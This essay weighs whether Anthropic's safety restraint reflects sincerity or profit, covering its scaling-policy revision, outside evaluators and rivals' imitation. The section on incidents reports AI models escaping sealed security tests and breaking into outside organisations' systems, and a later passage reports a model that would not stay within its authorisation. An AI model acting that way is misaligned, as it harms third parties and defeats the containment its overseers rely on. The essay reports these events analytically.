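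Anthropic lost some trust over the revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, expected some people to be upset, and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was making a commitment it could not later undo. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let the pledge look firmer than it was, and they think people might now have less confidence in its new commitments. Their own first reaction was negative, but they came to favor the revision on balance. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause, so they had little trust in the pledge to lose.

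Sales show no sign of damage. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than doubled in about seven weeks from mid-February. But Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use on the day it published the revision, and Dario Amodei refused it two days later. Many people who might have heard that Anthropic had dropped a safety pledge heard instead that it had defied the Pentagon on principle. Nobody can separate the effects of the revision and the refusal on sales, and the refusal may have hidden any harm the revision did.

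Anthropic had introduced protections against chemical and biological weapons at what it called "reasonable costs", and it kept them. It gave up a promise that could have become ruinously expensive and that most customers had no reason to keep track of. The revision is weak evidence of motive, because an insincere firm would have made the same choice as a sincere one that believed Anthropic's argument about less responsible developers.

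Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. According to Williams and Freund, the company accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, which makes damage to its reputation the only penalty. Few customers are likely to keep track. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July. Even if most of the changes were minor, a buyer would have had to reread the policy about once a month to know what Anthropic was promising.

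### Incidents that nobody outside had noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations' systems during security tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

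The victims Anthropic had reached were unaware of the incidents, so $k$ looks very small, and we might expect an insincere firm to have kept quiet. The disclosure is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but less than it seems, because Anthropic's investigators and the outside firm that helped run the tests also knew about the incidents once Anthropic had found them. If, to use invented numbers, 50 people knew and each had a 1% chance of telling a journalist within a year, the chance of a leak was about 40%. After a leak, Anthropic would have looked far worse than if it had reported the incidents itself. It also disclosed them at a good time, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when it could describe its incidents as mainly operational failures and point out how they differed from OpenAI's.

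The incidents also slowed some of Anthropic's work. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Later it paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A few months before that pause, Anthropic had withdrawn the pledge to pause. It had also argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Without figures for the length and cost of the delays, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic made a real sacrifice or the repairs that any company would make after such an embarrassment.

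Again, there is little evidence of lost customers. Revenue rose by 47% in the quarter that began about four weeks before the disclosure. Growth was slower than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz attributed this to other causes, such as disappointing models. Yeni Şafak reports that in August Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending on Vercel, a platform for software developers, even though freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic.

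Most buyers may have thought the incidents had little to do with them. Alspach (2026) writes in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that such cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced models for hacking ability. A law firm that uses Claude to summarise contracts doesn't run such tests. It might still worry that a model with access to its email could do something it shouldn't, and the usual response is to give the model less access, whoever made it.

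### OpenAI's revenue after the attack

OpenAI is a useful comparison because the attack on Hugging Face was more serious than anything Anthropic disclosed. OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept rising. The Business Times put its run rate above \$40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put it close to \$70 billion on 29 September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears \$70B*, 2026).

Axios relied on unnamed sources, and an increase of up to 75% in less than seven weeks is so large that the two reports may have measured different things. OpenAI also cut some of its prices in July and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers who were troubled by the attack might have bought more anyway because the new model was better or the old ones were cheaper. Still, the figures make it unlikely that large numbers of customers left.

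They are a less reliable guide to what would happen to Anthropic after an equally serious incident. If buyers had never paid OpenAI extra for being careful, they had no premium to withdraw. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, a firm with a safety premium of 10 a year stands to lose 90, while one with a premium of 2 stands to lose 18.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and criticised both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 164 million views.

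Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier the same year because of its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, which cites his interview with the Wall Street Journal. What he saw of the company wasn't enough to keep him, so he is an example of both halves of the hiring argument. But he also told the Journal that Anthropic's safety work is sincere, though hard to protect when competitors are moving. This is better evidence of sincerity than similar statements from Anthropic's executives, since he had just left and was publicly accusing the company of recklessness. It is still one person's impression after less than a year. His account also suggests that a company can be sincere about safety and still behave in ways a well-informed employee finds irresponsible.

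Some senior colleagues shared his fears but stayed. City AM reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research leader, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. Both men may think they can do more good inside the company, and they may also have shares they don't want to give up, so their staying is weak evidence that they approve of its conduct.

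The damage could affect recruitment without reducing the number of hires. SignalFire estimated in January that 95% of candidates accepted Anthropic's offers. If Coxon's post reduced this to 90%, Anthropic would have to make 1,111 offers to hire 1,000 people, up from 1,053, which it could easily do. But the 58 extra refusals might come mostly from people who care a lot about safety. Anthropic would then replace them with equally able people who care less, and the change would not show up in its headcount or retention rate. Over time it would also have fewer employees who might resign over a careless decision, so it would risk losing fewer staff by making one.

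The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He also supported placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The evaluators could raise $k$ considerably, since they would see things that customers can't. Anthropic gives up nothing on the slowdown until its competitors agree to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

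### The split with old allies

By the time it listed on the stock market, Anthropic had also lost support among people who work on AI safety elsewhere. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent figures in the field now regard the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI by themselves.

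Adler was describing people he knows, not survey results, and a hundred protesters are few in a city the size of San Francisco. The split could still matter to Anthropic because most of its early employees came from this community. If its members advise talented students to work elsewhere, Anthropic loses recruits who would have accepted less pay for a job they believed in. The company can afford to offer them more, but the hiring benefit $H$ in the sceptical argument would shrink.

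The damage might affect business customers later. A bank that cares about work on catastrophic risk has to rely on experts, because it can't judge the work itself. For years many of the obvious experts were on good terms with Anthropic. Few banks are likely to have consulted them, and those that did probably won't cancel a working contract over a dispute about how AI might develop in the 2030s.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic also told Nolan that the company had struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. A safety culture can weaken simply because a company has hired thousands of people quickly, even if nobody decided to care less about safety.

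### How much a lapse could hurt Anthropic

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could act against their users' intentions, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This had already happened by then. Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards.

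The State of AI argues that warning about catastrophe helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors for five years, whereas the same statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. Shareholders who lose money after a safety failure may examine whether the company described the danger honestly. This liability adds a penalty that doesn't depend on customers, though it applies mainly to companies that mislead investors. A company can avoid it by disclosing a risk and then taking it.

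A company known for safety has more to lose from a lapse, as the bond model implies, and customers may also resent the hypocrisy. But a good reputation can also limit the damage. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a careless one has a 30% chance. After an incident, a customer who was 90% sure that a supplier was careful should still be 75% sure, a drop of 15 percentage points. One who was only 50% sure should drop 25 points, to 25%. Whether a lapse would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals therefore depends on whether customers pay enough extra for a trusted supplier that a smaller loss of confidence would still lose it more revenue.

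### Indifferent buyers or slow ones

The events of 2026 may show that business customers don't punish a supplier for lapses that harm somebody else. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so they could have left quickly. They did react quickly when Anthropic began keeping their data for 30 days. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that the software company Palantir demanded irrevocable guarantees against storage before it would offer Anthropic's latest model to its own customers. Nvidia kept Anthropic's models away from its more sensitive work, and the consulting firm Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for some cybersecurity projects. Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option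 for firms using advanced AI*, and it gave way in less than three months.

Customers seem to have objected more to the data rule, which was a safety measure, than to the safety failures in July, because the rule affected their own files. The bond model would predict this reaction.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a customer who disliked the data rule could get better terms from OpenAI. A customer worried about AI agents breaking into other people's systems had little reason to switch there, because OpenAI's agents had done worse. If incidents damage every leading supplier at once, customers may trust all of them less without switching.

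The other reading is that the damage is real but slow, and that growing demand hides it. If the July disclosure cost Anthropic 3% of third-quarter sales, or more than \$500 million, revenue would have grown by 51% without it instead of 47%. Nobody outside the company could detect that difference. A customer who had planned to spend ten times as much as last year but spent only eight times as much would still appear in the accounts as a large increase in sales.

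There are some signs of slower reactions. National Law Review's *“Rogue” AI Agents* advises buyers to limit what agents may do, demand prompt notice of incidents and check who pays if an agent causes damage. Such clauses take effect as contracts come up for negotiation, and could make each sale less profitable without reducing the number of sales. Das and Aryan quote the head of an engineering company who thinks most businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now, partly for security. They also cite a survey of 500 companies from earlier in the year, in which only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Some of this caution must therefore have causes other than the summer's incidents, and it applies to agents in general.

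The evidence slightly favours the view that customers are indifferent to the damage. Coxon resigned three weeks before the end of the third quarter and the protest took place in November, so the published revenue figures could hardly show their effects. The February revision and the July disclosure had more time to affect sales, and no loss from either is visible.

If customers don't mind when Anthropic is careless, they probably don't pay much for its caution, so its restraint earns back little of what it costs. That would weaken the sceptic's case by making the restraint better evidence of sincerity. It would also mean that the fear of losing customers would do little to restrain Anthropic's leaders if they stopped caring about safety.

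Since the listing, outsiders have been able to use the share price as a faster measure than quarterly revenue. At the market value after the first day of trading, a 1% fall was worth \$17.5 billion, and they can compare any fall after the next incident with how other technology shares moved that day. Earlier estimates of Anthropic's value are much harder to interpret. Yeni Şafak reports that they fell from \$2 trillion in mid-August to about \$1.5 trillion in late October, a period that included Coxon's resignation but also slowing growth and falling prices. Even a clear drop on the day of an incident might reflect investors' fear of lawsuits and new regulation more than their fear of losing customers.

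## Whether rivals copy restraint that pays

The fourth step of the sceptical argument is that an insincere firm would have held back just as Anthropic did. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI sell to many of the same customers and want to hire many of the same researchers. If restraint plainly pays, they should hold back too, whatever they think about safety.

Rivals' failure to copy Anthropic's restraint doesn't prove that Anthropic had a motive other than profit, because a strategy can be profitable for one company and unprofitable for the next that tries it. Anthropic's defenders can reply to the sceptic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back the first Claude, and was preparing to sell advertisements when Anthropic promised to have none. They can argue that rivals employ plenty of people to look for profitable ideas and would have copied restraint if it had looked like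 one.

### Room for one careful company

Rivals may not copy restraint even if it pays, because they might earn more by offering something different. Economists call this product differentiation. A small town, for example, may support one vegetarian restaurant but not two, so the second restaurant can do better by serving steak, even if its owner can see that the first is making money. Among AI companies, one might profit from being the careful one, another from showing advertisements to a huge consumer audience, and a third from low prices.

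Suppose there are two AI companies that care only about profit, and each earns 200 if neither is careful. Being careful costs a company 60 in delayed and lost sales. Some organisations will buy AI only from a careful supplier, and they are worth 100 in profit. If both companies are careful, they split these customers equally. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
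|---|---|---|
| Neither is careful | 200 | 200 |
| Only the first is careful | 240 | 200 |
| Both are careful | 190 | 190 |

The first company gains 40 by being careful. The second would lose 10 by doing the same, so it doesn't. The two companies behave differently even though they have the same motive, so an outsider would be wrong to think the first was the sincere one.

The result depends on where the careful company's customers come from. In the table, they would otherwise have bought from nobody. If the careful company took them all from its rival, the rival's profit would fall to 100. The rival would then copy, because it could win them back and earn 140. More generally, let $s$ be the share of the 100 that the careful company takes from its rival. By copying, the rival recovers $100s$ and gets half of the remaining $100(1-s)$, a total of $50(1+s)$. This exceeds the cost of 60 whenever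 $s$ is above a fifth.

Differentiation is therefore a good reply to the defence when restraint attracts new customers, but a poor one when restraint attracts researchers, because the researchers who join Anthropic are often ones OpenAI or Google wanted. If restraint saved a lot on hiring, rivals should have quickly copied whatever the researchers admired. Differentiation also does little to explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, since refusing put billions at risk for a very uncertain return.

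### Published frameworks and outside tests

Rivals have adopted some of Anthropic's practices, or at least similar ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the host asked Amodei how he would answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was all marketing. One of his examples was the Responsible Scaling Policy. He said Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

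OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Dubach points out that the similarities don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since the companies were under similar regulatory pressure. The timing gives him some support, because sixteen AI companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish a framework the same month DeepMind's came out. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. Imitation is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's framework, but government pressure probably explains more of the later ones. Fear of liability explains little, because plaintiffs can use a written promise against the company that made it.

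Publishing a framework also takes little effort, so a company can copy one without practising any restraint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one.

Governments also helped bring about outside testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let a US government centre evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024. The agency is the most likely reason that five companies with such different reputations signed similar agreements with it. OpenAI began working with private evaluators earlier. In *Strengthening safety with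 external testing*, it dates its support for independent tests of unreleased models to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

### Evaluators with and without Slack

The clearest case of copying began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to check whether the company followed its own safety practices. He also called on governments to require the same of its competitors. That same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do it too. He called it a good idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

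Anthropic began carrying out its pledge in October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

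OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts these six, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

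In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the evaluators' main job in Amodei's proposal. He quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised it publicly. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that nobody has yet set standards for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

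Imitation explains Altman's pledge well, since he made it within hours and in Amodei's terms. Political pressure may explain the November agreements better. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed with President Trump in September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to want outside experts it can point to, and to control what they write down.

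OpenAI copied the announcement, which cost almost nothing, but withheld much of the access that could expose trade secrets or embarrassing mistakes. We would expect OpenAI to have granted full access if it were clearly profitable, so this suggests that full access has a net cost, at least for OpenAI. That makes Anthropic's arrangement with METR better evidence of its sincerity than its original promise.

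It isn't strong evidence, though, because a company that recruits on its reputation for safety gains more from openness than its rivals do. Anthropic also limits how open it is. Reuters reported in October that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In November METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot", partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A company could well have made the same redactions whether or not its concern for safety was sincere.

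### Models that OpenAI and Meta held back

OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners before releasing them to the public in July 2026, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had pressed for a staggered release, and that OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing them publicly. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, at first only for businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says this "echoes" the release of Mythos. By then OpenAI had seen Anthropic withhold a model without obvious damage to its sales, and the Commerce Department force Anthropic to switch off two others, either of which could explain OpenAI's caution.

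Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI hardly needed Anthropic's example to do this. A model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product, and after the attack on Hugging Face another break-in could easily have ended in court. Fear of liability seems the best commercial explanation.

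Sincere concern is also a plausible motive. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes an essay from about three weeks earlier in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. OpenAI also has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. He said its requests for more data had held up a release at other times. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, finds this encouraging but notes in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that few details are available about when and why the committee stepped in.

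OpenAI didn't advertise these delays, and they became public only in court. They may therefore be better evidence of its motives than some of Anthropic's well-publicised decisions are of Anthropic's, although they could have been short or cost the company little money. The delays are also a problem for the defence of Anthropic, which depends on the assumption that OpenAI would copy anything profitable and nothing else. If OpenAI is partly sincere, it may hold back even when that is unprofitable, so its restraint would be weak evidence about whether restraint is profitable.

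Meta's delay of a Muse model is harder to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay three days after Amodei's essay, while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay helped his argument because it suggested that companies can be trusted to decide for themselves when to wait. That doesn't show that Meta delayed the model to make this argument. Meta may have been worried about the model, or the model may not have been ready.

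### The race to the top

The "race to the top" depends on competitors copying Anthropic. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then push other companies to adopt it. He writes that many recruits have told him they joined because of such a practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect.

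This fits the two-company example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic over OpenAI, Anthropic's gain is OpenAI's loss ($s$ is close to 1), so copying becomes worthwhile. By asking recruits to explain their choice, Amodei makes sure that the losing company knows what to copy. However, he is describing his own success, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies in that passage. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, leading other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Rivals could then become more careful because of a misunderstanding, which he thinks would usually do more good than harm.

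Someone who mainly wants to prevent disasters needn't worry much about why a company copies a rival's restraint. But motive still affects how faithfully it copies, since a company that wants to impress job candidates has little reason to copy what they can't see. OpenAI's evaluators may be an example. Candidates heard about the pledge in September, but few will ever compare the evaluators' terms of access.

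Amodei acknowledges that the race also has a drawback. He thinks it works best if Anthropic leads, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low in his view and its competitors copy its speed as well as its safeguards. Dubach suggests comparing how quickly new capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. In May 2026 he thought capabilities were spreading faster.

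### Where profit stops

Companies stop copying precautions for profit when the next one costs more than it brings in. Slowing down is probably the most important example. Suppose a six-month slowdown costs a company 100 if its rivals carry on and take its customers, but only 20 if everyone slows down. A company that slows down alone earns back 30 through its reputation, so its net cost is 70. If everyone slows down, no company stands out and none earns anything back, so the net cost to each is 20.

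An insincere company won't choose to slow down in either case. A sincere company that values the added safety at 60 won't slow down alone either, but it would welcome a rule that made everyone slow down. The rule would need a penalty, because any company that kept going while the others waited could take their customers.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

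Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, arguing that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself. He writes that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation changes what is profitable by rewarding some uses and punishing others. He also notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Amodei accepts much of this. He wants a law that includes independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wants a government agency to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

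In the example, only the sincere company favours the rule, so support for regulation should reveal something about motive. In practice, a company can say it supports regulation without giving up much. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf three days before Amodei's September essay. A company might also support rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. Support is more informative when the specific rules a company proposes would hurt it. Amodei says that complying with a new law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

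Governments may not want to extend restraint. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration staggered the release of GPT-5.6, so it doesn't oppose every delay, but it also punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military use.

### How success weakens the evidence

Suppose the race to the top works, and that one of four AI companies is sincere but outsiders don't know which. The sincere company holds back a dangerous model with probability 0.9. The other three do so more often as customers and recruits reward restraint more.

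| Chance that each insincere company holds back | Average number of companies holding back | Chance that a company that holds back is the sincere one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 75% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 25% |

In the bottom row the public is much better protected, because nearly every company holds back. But an outsider who sees one company hold back learns nothing about its motives, since the chance that it is sincere is still 25%, as it was before anyone acted. If Anthropic were the sincere company, it would have given up its best way of proving its sincerity in exchange for safer competitors, and a sincere company should welcome that trade.

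Copying doesn't make Anthropic's earlier decisions less informative about motive, because that depends on the return managers expected at the time. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is research rather than restraint, but it shows how expected returns can change. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability had no commercial value for roughly the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that the company published all of this work for others to use. By November 2026, Mowshowitz was citing a report that OpenAI had considered paying more than \$5 billion for Goodfire, an interpretability company that is now one of its four assessors. Anthropic's early spending on interpretability is still some evidence that its founders cared about more than profit, but any company that had seen that price could be expected to spend the same way today.
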